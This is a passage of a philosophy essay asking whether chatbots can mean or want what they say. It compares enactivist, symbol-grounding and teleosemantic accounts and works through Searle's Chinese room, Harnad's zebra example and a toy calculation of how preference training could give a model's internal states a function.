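Barandiaran and Almendros say that a chatbot's model never realises its mistake unless somebody prompts it, but models that write out long chains of reasoning often correct themselves partway through. They also call chatbots reactive, but the bacterium reacts to sugar, so reactivity doesn't distinguish the two. Their claim about normativity is the best supported, because a model's continued existence doesn't depend on its meeting any standard of its own.

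### From the bacterium to conversation

The view also has to account for language, which bacteria don't have. The cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann describe what it takes to be a *linguistic agent*. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) summarises their account as emphasising embodiment, participation and precariousness. Embodiment means that what someone does with language belongs to the capacities and history of a particular body. Participation means that she takes part in an activity that more than one party regulates. Precariousness means that it is never certain that she or the conversation will continue, and that this has consequences for both.

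The child who says "Give me water" meets all three conditions. She is thirsty, and she has asked for drinks before. If her father says "In a minute", she may wait, or ask again more loudly, and he may give in or get cross. Either of them can spoil the exchange, and if it goes badly she stays thirsty. A chatbot that prints the same sentence loses nothing if the user closes the window. (*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* goes on to propose artificial agents with engineered versions of all three.)

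Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a *language automaton*, or a "library-that-talks", rather than a linguistic agent. An automaton operates without anybody's help but doesn't define its own aims. They reject the popular comparison with parrots, partly because parrots are living agents that adapt to their surroundings. They describe ChatGPT's output as *purpose-structured*, because the people who wrote its training text had purposes, and *purpose-bounded*, because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible, but they don't think it is *purposeful*.

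On their account, a chatbot's aboutness is borrowed from written words, whose own aboutness is borrowed too. When the chatbot reasons in writing before it answers, that writing also shapes its later output. The chatbot is a little further from the child than the charity's loudspeaker is, because the charity chose the sentence that the loudspeaker plays.

But some conversations with chatbots seem to go well, and in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) try to explain what happens in them. They start from *participatory sense-making*, the enactive theory of how people make meaning together, which requires at least two autonomous agents who affect each other and both stay autonomous. If you complain to a friend about the same problem for the eleventh time, he may be tired of it, worried about you, or looking for a way to disagree with your description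 without hurting you. You have to deal with his concerns as well as your own, and Cuffari and colleagues think that people develop through this kind of friction.

A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely, and its operators can set it up to agree with everything. It can also infuriate users by not doing what they ask, and it may contradict them if they say that the earth is flat. Cuffari and colleagues say that this friction differs from friction with a friend because the chatbot has no standards of its own to defend. They call what people do with it *susceptive sense-making*. The user does more of the interpreting than she would with another person, and may hardly notice because the exchange runs so smoothly. People are good at filling in for a missing partner. They rehearse arguments with absent friends, and some users of automated insulin systems, which look nothing like a person or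 an animal, have spoken for the device as if it had a voice.

This is a plausible explanation of how a conversation could be real for the user without there being anyone at the other end. It isn't separate evidence that there is no one there, though. Cuffari and colleagues take that from Barandiaran and Almendros, and an account of how people fill in for a partner doesn't tell us whether in a given case the partner is missing. (People also fill in a good deal when they talk to babies.)

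### Why a robot body doesn't help

Those who trace meaning to the needs of a living body argue that putting the program in a robot with cameras and hands, as an engineer might suggest, would give it the wrong kind of body.

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue in *Glamour muscles* that a system is embodied only if it keeps renegotiating what its body is, what it does and whether it holds together. Moving through physical space is not enough, in their view. A robot's movements affect what its cameras pick up next, which may help it learn faster, but like an image classifier it still turns given inputs into given outputs, and its designers decided what counts as an input or an output. Beaulieu and Kriegman call such machines "glamour muscles" because the machines copy the outward form of living things while people make and maintain their bodies. They conclude that a program that cannot move could,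 under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

They use the example of a phone, whose makers can program it to give increasingly urgent warnings as the battery runs down. The phone still doesn't care whether anyone charges it. If it "dies" tonight, its owner can plug it in tomorrow and it will work as before. Just making the phone more fragile wouldn't be enough to make it care. Whirlpools and soufflés fall apart easily, but nothing about how they are organised works to prevent it.

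Some robots detect a low battery and plug themselves in. Bickhard grants that they are a bit more like the flame than an ordinary computer is, but says that nearly every part of such a robot is still like the rock. A robot switched off for a year will be mostly unchanged. Bacteria, except those that form dormant spores, can't shut down for long without losing the parts they would need to start again.

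Jaeger goes further and denies that algorithms act at all, even when they control a robot. His first reason is that engineers keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as possible, so that operators can load the same chatbot onto another server if one fails. A cell has no such separation, because the processes that carry out its instructions also build it. His second reason is that people provide an algorithm's goals, its data and the environment it runs in. He says that an algorithm, even one that drives a car, always acts on behalf of some agent or doesn't act. An organism's basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal.

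The argument from goals is not convincing as it stands. A solicitor who acts on behalf of her client still acts. Jaeger can answer that the solicitor also has goals of her own, but then he must explain what makes a goal somebody's own. The test can't be that nothing outside the system produced the goal, since natural selection produced the bacterium's goals. Jaeger needs to say that a goal is a system's own when the system exists only by pursuing it. This is the central idea of the biological view, and it needs a defence. Some of his inferences about performance also look wrong. In 2023 he wrote that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or common sense, but Lemelin, who is sceptical of machine understanding, finds that language models handle both well.

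### Can need explain what words mean?

There is a large gap between a bacterium responding to sugar and a person meaning something by the word "water". The state that keeps the bacterium swimming could be about sugar, food, or whatever sets off its receptors, or it might amount to no more than "carry on". The bacterium's need explains why swimming towards the sweetener was a mistake. But it doesn't settle which of these descriptions is right, because in the places bacteria normally live, the things that set off those receptors are mostly sugars they can eat.

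The child's sentence is much more specific. She can also reuse its words in other sentences, to say "Give him water" or "There is no water", or to ask whether there is water on Mars when she isn't thirsty. Nothing in a bacterium can be separated and reused like this. Philosophers use the term *propositional* for the content of a whole sentence, which can be true or false, or which someone can carry out. Needs alone don't seem to produce this kind of content.

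Enactive authors can reply that they use the bacterium to show where significance begins, not as an example of a speaker. Barandiaran and Almendros add that in animals with nervous systems, habits of perceiving and acting support one another and form a new level of organisation, whose standards go beyond metabolism. Birhane and McGann add participation with others. On this view, propositions appear later, with shared language, and they depend on the earlier levels without being made out of them.

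That is a reasonable reply, but it means that need explains less. If a shared practice makes the child's word mean water and not milk, then her thirst explains why she said it, and perhaps why it was a request, but not what the word means. Someone who thinks that meaning lies in public language could accept this and still ask why everyone who takes part in the practice has to be alive. Enactivists answer that two parties can regulate an activity together only if both have something to lose in it. I find this plausible for promises and apologies, but it is harder to see why it should hold for a statement like "It is raining".

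### Why self-maintenance?

The view also has to explain why standards should come from staying alive rather than from the many other aims a system can have. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, 18 is worse than 19, and for a chess program, losing is worse than drawing.

Enactivists reply that somebody else chose those standards and could have chosen differently. The thermostat works just as well if you turn the dial to 5. But a bacterium that started regulating itself towards its own breakdown would soon die, so its standard isn't one that an observer has picked for it.

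This shows that the bacterium's standard is less arbitrary, but not quite that breaking down is *bad for* the bacterium. A flame also depends on what keeps it going, and hardly anyone thinks going out is bad for the flame. Adaptivity distinguishes the bacterium from the flame, but thermostats also regulate. Enactivists think the combination of dependence and regulation matters, as in a system that regulates the conditions of its own existence. They may be right. Their main support is that living things, the only clear examples we have of things with a stake, have both features. But living things also share many other features, so this support is not very strong.

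Some organisms don't put their own survival first. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. A father in a drought may give his child the last of the water, and a prisoner on hunger strike may refuse food until she dies. Jaeger explains most such cases by inclusive fitness, the idea that an organism can pass on its genes by helping its relatives. He treats human suicide as a peculiar exception that takes considerable effort against an innate instinct. But if the salmon's standard comes from what helped its ancestors leave offspring, its source is a history of selection, as teleosemantics holds, rather than self-maintenance.

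Barandiaran and Almendros explain the hunger striker better. They argue that a person is also a network of habits and commitments that sustains itself through her actions, and that its standards can conflict with those of her body. One of their examples is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because of who he takes himself to be. The hunger striker may be starving herself to remain the person she is, which would be caring in Haugeland's sense.

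The drawback of this answer is that it makes metabolism only one source of standards among others. Barandiaran and Almendros doubt that systems like today's language models will ever meet a requirement as strong as living embodiment, but they allow that somebody might discover a genuinely digital kind of agency. In that case premise 3 would be too strong, and would have to be weakened to the claim that something is at stake only for a system that must maintain some organisation of its own, living or not.

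## The view that words need senses, and the reply that thought does not

The child who asks for water has seen it, drunk it and spilled it. Some psychologists and computer scientists think a chatbot would need this experience, but not her thirst, to mean anything by the word. On their view, a word means something to a speaker only if something connects it to what it stands for, and the senses provide that connection for words like "water".

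### The Chinese room

The view owes much to an argument in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) about story-reading programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but anyone who knows about restaurants will answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could also answer questions like this, because they held general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

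Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols across batches purely by shape and for choosing which symbols to hand back. Without his knowing it, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, but he does that by understanding them.

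The man in Searle's Chinese room does everything the program does, but he understands no Chinese. Even if he were starving, he wouldn't know that the symbols were about hamburgers. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

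That answer is weaker than it looks, because a part of a man can do things that he can't. His immune system, for example, can recognise a virus he has never heard of. Searle considers whether a Chinese-speaking subsystem might share the man's head with an English-speaking one. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". A defender of the systems reply will say this assumes what Searle has to prove. But he raises the fair question of what could make a squiggle refer to hamburgers when nothing in the room has ever encountered one.

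### The robot reply

The robot reply is an attempt to answer that question. Suppose engineers put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it does something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the idea is that causal relations to things would ground the robot's symbols in the outside world.

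Searle first points out that anyone who says this has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, so when a hamburger comes into view, he just gets another symbol. He doesn't know that these symbols come from a camera, or that some of the symbols he hands back make the robot's legs move.

If this argument is sound, a body with sensors and limbs is not enough for understanding, and an engineer can't make a chatbot mean what it says by giving it a camera. The same argument seems to apply to bodily needs. When the robot's battery runs low, the man receives one more squiggle and matches it with others until the robot drives to its charger, without knowing that the battery was low. Enactivists can answer that the argument only works if there is a program separate from the body, which a living cell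 doesn't have. Searle's own view is that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have and that other materials might share. He compares this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. He doesn't say what the powers are, or that needing food has anything to do with them.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) accepts Searle's Chinese room argument and asks what would fix the problem. He describes trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each string of marks you look up leads only to more strings. This would be very hard, but people who decipher ancient scripts can do something similar because they already have a first language and some experience of the world.

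Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, and that a program which handles only symbols is in the same position. He adds in a footnote that having everything ever written in Chinese wouldn't help. In 1990 the footnote only answered a possible objection, but the case it describes is now fairly close to how developers first train a language model.

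Harnad's solution starts from what a person needs to use the word "horse". Horses cast shapes on her retinas, and her nervous system makes copies of these shapes, which he calls *iconic representations*. By comparing the copies, she can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. But she can't use them to identify which animals are horses, because there are far too many and they blend into one another. For that she needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else she might confuse with them. She has to learn most of these from experience. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them by adjusting itself in response to feedback about the right names.

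At this stage "horse" is still only a label that she produces when a horse is there. Harnad says that neither the icons nor the categories mean anything by themselves, and that she also has to be able to combine the labels into descriptions. Suppose she has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra, and someone tells her that

$$\text{"zebra"} = \text{"horse"} \;\&\; \text{"stripes"}.$$

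Let $h(x)$ be 1 if her horse detector accepts an animal $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s(x)$ do the same for stripes. Her test for zebras is then

$$z(x) = h(x) \times s(x).$$

A grey mare scores 1 for being a horse and 0 for having stripes, which multiply to 0. A tiger scores 0 × 1 = 0 and a zebra scores 1 × 1 = 1, so someone who can recognize horses and stripes can pick out a zebra the first time she sees one. A pony in a striped blanket also scores 1, so she may need a longer definition, but she will understand the extra words only if they are grounded too. The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" is "striped horse", which doesn't help somebody who can't connect either part to anything.

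Not every word needs its own link to the senses. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) describes how he and his colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. Many of the arrows form circles, as when "large" defines "big" and "big" defines "large". The smallest set of words that breaks every circle has about a thousand members, and definitions can lead from those words to all the others. Harnad warns that lexicographers write dictionaries for adults and that children don't learn words this way. But the result helps him explain how someone can learn a word like "democracy", which names something nobody can point at. She can learn it from definitions, as long as they eventually lead back to words she has learned through her senses.

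### What Harnad says about chatbots and robots

Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, but he denies that it understands anything. He argues this in a long conversation with GPT-4, the model behind it. He says that the model has no direct grounding in the senses and therefore cannot get indirect grounding from definitions, because a definition can ground a new word only for someone who has already grounded the words in the definition. If the model tells a user that a zebra is a striped horse, the user may learn something about zebras, as she could from a dictionary. But he says a dictionary's words are "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote it, and that the model's words depend in the same way on the people who wrote its training text.

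*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because the text they work from already has meaning. That would explain how a model can be useful without understanding anything, but it doesn't rule out the model acquiring its own grounding from the text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that text-only models can do this.

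Harnad also answers Searle's argument about the robot. A program stays the same whatever runs it, so Searle can run it himself and see whether understanding comes with it. But a camera turning light into signals isn't just running a program. The man inside the robot does only part of what the robot does, and he can't take over the camera's part by memorising it. If he did that part himself, by looking at the hamburger, he might soon work out what the squiggle stood for.

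This is a good answer, but it shows only that Searle hasn't refuted the robot reply, not that the robot understands. Harnad also doesn't think that attaching a camera to a finished chatbot would be enough. He thinks picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the work. He wants a machine that can do everything people do with both objects and words, a standard he calls the Total Turing Test. He also thinks that understanding feels like something, and that passing this test wouldn't guarantee the feeling. Searle agrees that we couldn't resist crediting such a robot with a mind until we learned that it was following a program.

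### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about systems trained only on text. They imagined two people who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can say something encouraging. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their conclusion that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, however large it becomes.

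The example has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. A chatbot can give sensible advice about bears because many people have written about them, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. Bender and Koller can still reply that a survival manual also gives sensible advice and understands none of it. But if good answers aren't evidence of understanding, then the octopus's failure to help doesn't show that it lacks understanding, and the argument has to rest on Harnad's point about symbols and the world.

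Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them, so part of their argument concerns intention rather than the senses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics often conflate the complaint that a model's words have no connection to things in the world with the complaint that the model has no intention of communicating anything. A camera might help connect the words to things, but it wouldn't obviously give the model any intentions.

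### Knowing what water is and wanting some

Suppose a robot meets Harnad's standard. It recognises water in taps, glasses and puddles, and it can pour a drink and talk about rain. If it says "Give me water" and you bring a glass of gin, it can tell that you brought the wrong thing. On the grounding view, it knows what its sentence is about, but that view doesn't imply that the robot wants water. A thirsty dog wants water but has no word for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* likewise separates having desires from understanding a language, and allows that a sophisticated robot might have a dog's desires and beliefs without the language.

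So this position supports only half the argument from poems and demands. It implies that a text-only chatbot doesn't understand the demand it prints, but not that the chatbot has nothing at stake.

Harnad comes close to bringing needs back in. In one of his examples, a castaway is on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. She has to learn which are which by trial and error, corrected by being fed or getting sick. He describes learning a category as learning to do "the right thing with the right kind of thing", and for the castaway the right thing depends on what keeps her alive. A network that learns to label horses is also corrected, but its mistakes never make it ill. The sensory view doesn't need wants if correction alone is enough. But if the correction has to matter to the learner, the view is much closer to the enactivists' than it first appears.

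### Thinking without senses

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers attacks the idea that thought depends on perception in the first place. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states his target as the thesis that necessarily, anything that thinks has at some time had the capacity to sense:

$$\Box\,\forall S\,\forall t\,\bigl(\text{Thinks}(S,t) \rightarrow \exists t' \le t\;\text{CanSense}(S,t')\bigr).$$

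The claim is that thought necessarily requires senses, so one possible thinker that has never had them would refute it. Chalmers makes his task harder by defining sensing broadly, to include taking in information from outside, having sensory experiences, having picture-like representations and feeling one's own body.

Chalmers calls a being that thinks but has never had senses a *pure thinker*. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something similar, a man created fully grown in empty air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. This man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a machine that has never had any. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

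Chalmers argues that since such a machine seems conceivable, we should accept that it is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons, such as the theories that all concepts are partly sensory and that all thought involves the body or the surroundings. In each case, he thinks the evidence supports the claim for some thoughts but not all. For example, people's concept of red may well be partly sensory, but that is much less plausible for their concept of two.

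A follower of Harnad can reject the first step of Chalmers's argument. She can agree that she is imagining a machine that produces a proof about primes, but ask what makes its symbols stand for numbers. Chalmers says he isn't offering a theory of what gives thoughts their content, so he has no direct answer. He does shift the burden of proof to her, because many people find it obvious that arithmetic doesn't depend on eyesight.

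He also counts desiring as a kind of thinking. If a pure thinker could want to find a proof, something with no senses or bodily needs would have a want, and the argument from the body would fail. But he mostly argues from judgments, such as that one plus one is two, and it is far from clear that his reasoning applies to wants.

A language model receives text, so it isn't a pure thinker. Chalmers compares it with a being that can read and write but has no other senses. After reading that Obama was president for eight years and comes from Hawaii, this being could start to think about Obama, just as people who have only read about him do. The community's use of the name connects the reader to the man. The same could be true of "water". Chalmers claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't rule out thought, not that they actually think.

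### Grounding on the internet

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside them, but deny that a physical body has to supply it. They define intelligence as motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They think a system can predict language without grounding, but needs grounding for the other three. To understand causes, for instance, an agent has to act and see what changes, but it could do this in a digital environment.

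Their example is a language model agent that uses the internet, writes its own tools and keeps files as a memory. A person gives it the goal of making a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what each method earns and does more of what pays best. The person also gets it past websites that block bots, but has to leave all the ideas to the agent.

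The conclusion follows fairly easily from the definitions. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and their definitions of the four abilities don't mention it. Enactivists use "body" in a much more demanding sense. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just a difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment, which another sufficiently difficult goal could replace. This is plausible for intelligence, but the argument from demands is about whether the agent cares, and they say explicitly that an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent. *Motivation*, in their sense, requires states that rank as better or worse with respect to a goal, and a person can set that goal.

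The example is more interesting as a challenge to Harnad. An agent that creates, opens and deletes files deals directly with the things the word "file" stands for, whereas a web page about horses could be dismissed as another page of the dictionary. The agent can also find out when it has made a mistake, and it may have a better grasp of "file" than many people do. A sensory theorist could accept this and say that the agent's access to its files is a kind of perception and action, even without eyes or hands.

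### "Two" and "red"

Number words are the best case for Chalmers. Even Harnad accepts that words like "if" and "not" don't need a link to the senses, because they don't stand for things and a system can learn their use from patterns in text. "Two" may be more like "if" than like "cat", since much of what we know about two concerns its relations to other numbers. For instance, it comes after one and is the only even prime.

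The sensory theorist can answer that such relations don't settle which things the numerals stand for. Suppose every numeral stands for twice its usual number. "3 + 4 = 7" then means that six plus eight is fourteen, which is still true. If "×" also means "multiply and then halve", "3 × 4 = 12" means that half of six times eight is twenty-four, which is true too. A machine could get every sum right on either reading, but a child who counts three spoons is using "three" for three, not six. Harnad suggests that mathematicians' intuitions may also rest on what they have perceived.

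There are at least two ways to defend Chalmers here. One is to say that a number is just a position in a structure, so the two readings don't really differ. The other is to say that the pure thinker could count its own thoughts, since Chalmers allows that it might be aware of them. Ma and Narayanan's agent could count files. So even if something other than rules has to fix what number words mean, it needn't be sight or touch.

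The word "red" is a much harder case for Chalmers. He concedes that a being with only text couldn't fully master it, and compares that being with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black and white room. She can say that blood is red and that red is closer to orange than to green, but she learns something new when she goes outside. Chalmers mentions experiments in which models trained on text arranged colours much as models trained on images did, which suggests that text carries a lot of information about how colours are related. He still thinks that a reader without colour vision would only partly understand the word, and would depend on people who can see.

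The internet agent could open a photograph of a tomato, read the numbers that encode its colours, and learn to sort red pictures from green ones. This is roughly what Harnad requires of a category detector. But somebody had to point a camera at the tomato, so the agent still depends on eyesight other than its own. Chalmers adds that a system that processes images might fully possess the concept of red if it had sensory experiences, but that it is far from obvious that it would have them.

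The sensory theorist's best answer is that "horse", "stripes" and "wet" draw on the senses as "red" does, and that many abstract words depend on such words for their definitions. A person who learns about Obama from a newspaper can already connect "man" and "voice" to men and voices, but a model trained only on text has to borrow the meaning of every word. Chalmers needs to say that a system can do this even when it has no meanings of its own to start from. He may be right about reference, since if a community's use of "water" connects the word to water, it is hard to see why the connection should break when a machine reads it. But a chatbot without sensors could refer to water and still be unable to recognise it.

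## The view that function and training history give meaning

The word "water" on a bottle's label refers to water because of how people use the word. A chatbot's output may refer to water for the same reason, even if the states inside the chatbot are about nothing. To settle whether those states are about anything, philosophers need an account of how any physical state, in a brain or a computer, comes to be about something. One family of accounts starts from what the state is for.

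Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Many philosophers of biology explain this historically. Pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist, while the noise contributed nothing. *Teleosemantic* theories extend this explanation to aboutness. On these theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from a history of selection or learning.

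The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with indication, which doesn't require a function. Smoke indicates fire because fire causes it. Smoke from a machine at a concert doesn't indicate fire, but it isn't an error either. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" has gone wrong, because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is. Car makers gave the gauge that function. Dretske thought some states inside animals have functions that nobody gave them, and that these functions make it possible for the states to be wrong.

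Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, explained a state's meaning by looking instead at whatever uses the state. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. If most slaps were false alarms, a slap would be poor evidence of danger. On Millikan's account it would still mean danger, because diving helped beavers only when there was danger to escape.

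### Flies or small dark things

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog uses such signals to catch flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Has the frog made a mistake about the pellet?

On Millikan's account, the frog's signal is wrong when it snaps at a pellet. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when it got them food, so the signal means something like "food there", and there was no food. Karen Neander thought the signal is about something small, dark and moving. She argued that neuroscientists use this description to explain what the frog's visual system does. If a frog with damaged nerve cells ignores a passing fly, something is wrong with its vision, but the vision of a frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should.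 The pellet is small, dark and moving, so on her account the signal is correct even though the frog gets no food.

Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved past were mostly flies, so a mechanism for catching either would also catch the other. The bacterium and its sugar raised the same problem for the biological view, and adding a history doesn't solve it. Millikan and Neander each have a principled way to choose between the two meanings, but they choose differently because Millikan considers why snapping benefited frogs, while Neander considers what the frog's eye can pick out.

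Dretske thought that learning had an advantage over evolution here. In one of his examples, a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and from then on refuses monarchs and other butterflies that look like them. Before the meal, some state in the jay's visual system already indicated a butterfly with that pattern. Afterward, the same state makes the jay stay away because of what it indicated when the jay got sick. Dretske called this *recruitment*. What the state indicated to this particular jay helps explain what the jay now does, whereas evolution wired the frog's response long before the frog hatched.

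### Why Dretske denied that computers add

Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the Mental*, denied that computers even add, odd as that seems when a calculator given 2 + 3 displays 5. The marks on the keys stand for numbers because people use them that way, and the circuits respond only to voltages. If everyone agreed tomorrow to use "5" for the number eight, the calculator would still display "5". What the symbols mean makes no difference to what it does with them. Dretske later compared such cases to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant.

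In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) put a similar condition on information. He held that computers don't deal with numerical information in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* quotes him as saying that if machines really can add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". The same paper calls it ironic that critics now deny minds to machines for lacking emotion and perception, when philosophers traditionally treated calculation and other kinds of reasoning as what raised people above animals.

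Dretske thought that a machine, even one made of silicon and without a body, would have a better claim to meaning if its internal states indicated things independently of anyone's reading of them and came to control its behaviour because of what they indicated. The calculator's states did not come to control its behaviour in this way, since engineers wired them in advance. In a language model, an automatic procedure adjusts the connections according to how well the model performs, which is at least closer to what happened to the jay.

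### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can meet conditions of this kind. Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything without an outside reader. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about vectors, the long lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into and computes with.

They first separate five things that people call "grounding". Take whatever state in a system goes with the word "dog".

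- *Sensorimotor grounding* links it to other states that come from seeing, hearing or handling dogs.
- *Relational grounding* links it to the states for words like "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two people achieve when they make sure that they mean the same animal.
- *Epistemic grounding* links it to stored information, such as a database entry about dogs.
- *Referential grounding* links it to dogs.

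Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem Harnad illustrates with his dictionary. The other four kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what connects that second representation to dogs. (Words like "and" may again be an exception.) They raise the same objection to Harnad's own solution, because linking the word to a stored image of a dog doesn't explain what makes it an image of a dog. This is a little unfair to Harnad, whose detectors respond to actual horses and not just to pictures of them. Rhee, a physicist whose own proposal comes later, reports that in the final version they also recognise sensorimotor grounding in the sense of direct contact between sensors and the world. They deny that reference needs that either.

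The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a system's internal state to mean something. The state must have the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, and a model learns from what they wrote, much as most people learned about enriched uranium. In a 2026 Brains Blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the comparison is limited because a text-only model depends on other people's contact with the world for everything.

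The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of a model's states is to predict the next token, and a model can predict correctly even when the text is false. But a system can serve one function by performing another, as heart muscle pumps blood by contracting. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the function performed directly *proximate* and the one it serves *ultimate*. They think that predicting tokens can serve the further function of describing the world correctly, if training selects states because they help with that.

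Their main argument is about what developers do after the first round of training. Human judges compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those the judges preferred. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a second network to predict the judges' preferences and then trains the model to score well with it. Another, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and raises the probability of the preferred answer. In the simplest case, the judges consider only which answer is more accurate.

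### How a reward for truth could change what a state is for

Suppose a user asks whether water drains from sinks the other way round in Australia. Many people have written that it does, but in an ordinary sink the shape of the basin and the movement already in the water matter far more than the Earth's rotation. Imagine that two internal states affect which answer the model gives. The first, $a$, is usually 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The second, $c$, is 1 for an answer that is common in the training text and 0 for one that isn't. The model scores each answer as

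$$s = w\,a + v\,c,$$

where $w$ and $v$ are the strengths of the two states' influence. Its probability of choosing the true answer over the myth is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{true}} - s_{\text{myth}})}}.$$

Let the strengths $w$ and $v$ start at 1 and 2. The true answer scores 1 and the myth scores 2, so the probability $P$ that the model picks the true answer is 27 per cent. The judges prefer the true answer. One training step (with a step size of 1) changes each strength by $1 - P$, here 0.73, times the difference between the two answers in the corresponding state. This raises $w$ to 1.73, lowers $v$ to 1.27, and raises $P$ to 61 per cent.

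On other questions the true answer is also the common one, and a training step raises $v$ again. Over thousands of questions, $v$ moves up and down while $w$ mostly rises. By the end, the first state strongly influences the model's answers because it correlated with the truth during training. This is close to what Dretske calls recruitment. If the state later activates for a false statement, we can say that it has misrepresented the statement, since it now has a function and has failed to perform it.

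Real networks aren't this tidy. A state that tracked truth would depend on many others, including some that carry information about sinks, and the same training would strengthen those too. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model can get many answers wrong and still have states about the world, because whether it has them depends on what training selected its states for. They claim this only for subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy.

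Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training should decide whether a model's states are about anything. One reply is that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate matters. That seems right, since a frog's states can have content even though its abilities are limited.

### Cameras and robot arms again

If a system's states get their content from their function and training history, adding a camera isn't enough to give them content. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, has a thin kind of sensorimotor grounding because it links words to images. But its training rewards only correct matches, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states any function concerning the things in the pictures.

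SayCan connects a language model to a robot body. The model breaks a spoken instruction into steps, and separate software moves the robot to carry them out. Developers don't train the model further on whether the robot succeeds, so if its states weren't about sponges before it was connected to the robot, they still aren't when the robot picks one up. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither extra senses nor a body is sufficient for referential grounding. Neither is necessary if a text-only model can get that grounding from feedback.

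They think that robots gain something when training covers the whole process from perceiving to acting. RT-2, for example, starts as a model trained on text and images, which developers then train to control a robot. Training can preserve states that carry information about where a cup is because those states helped the robot grasp cups. In their 2026 post, they say that the most interesting systems have moved in this direction since their first draft, and they mention Google's Gemini Robotics. Harnad also denied that adding a camera to a finished chatbot would be enough, so they disagree with him less about robots than about text.

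### Truth, approval or likely text

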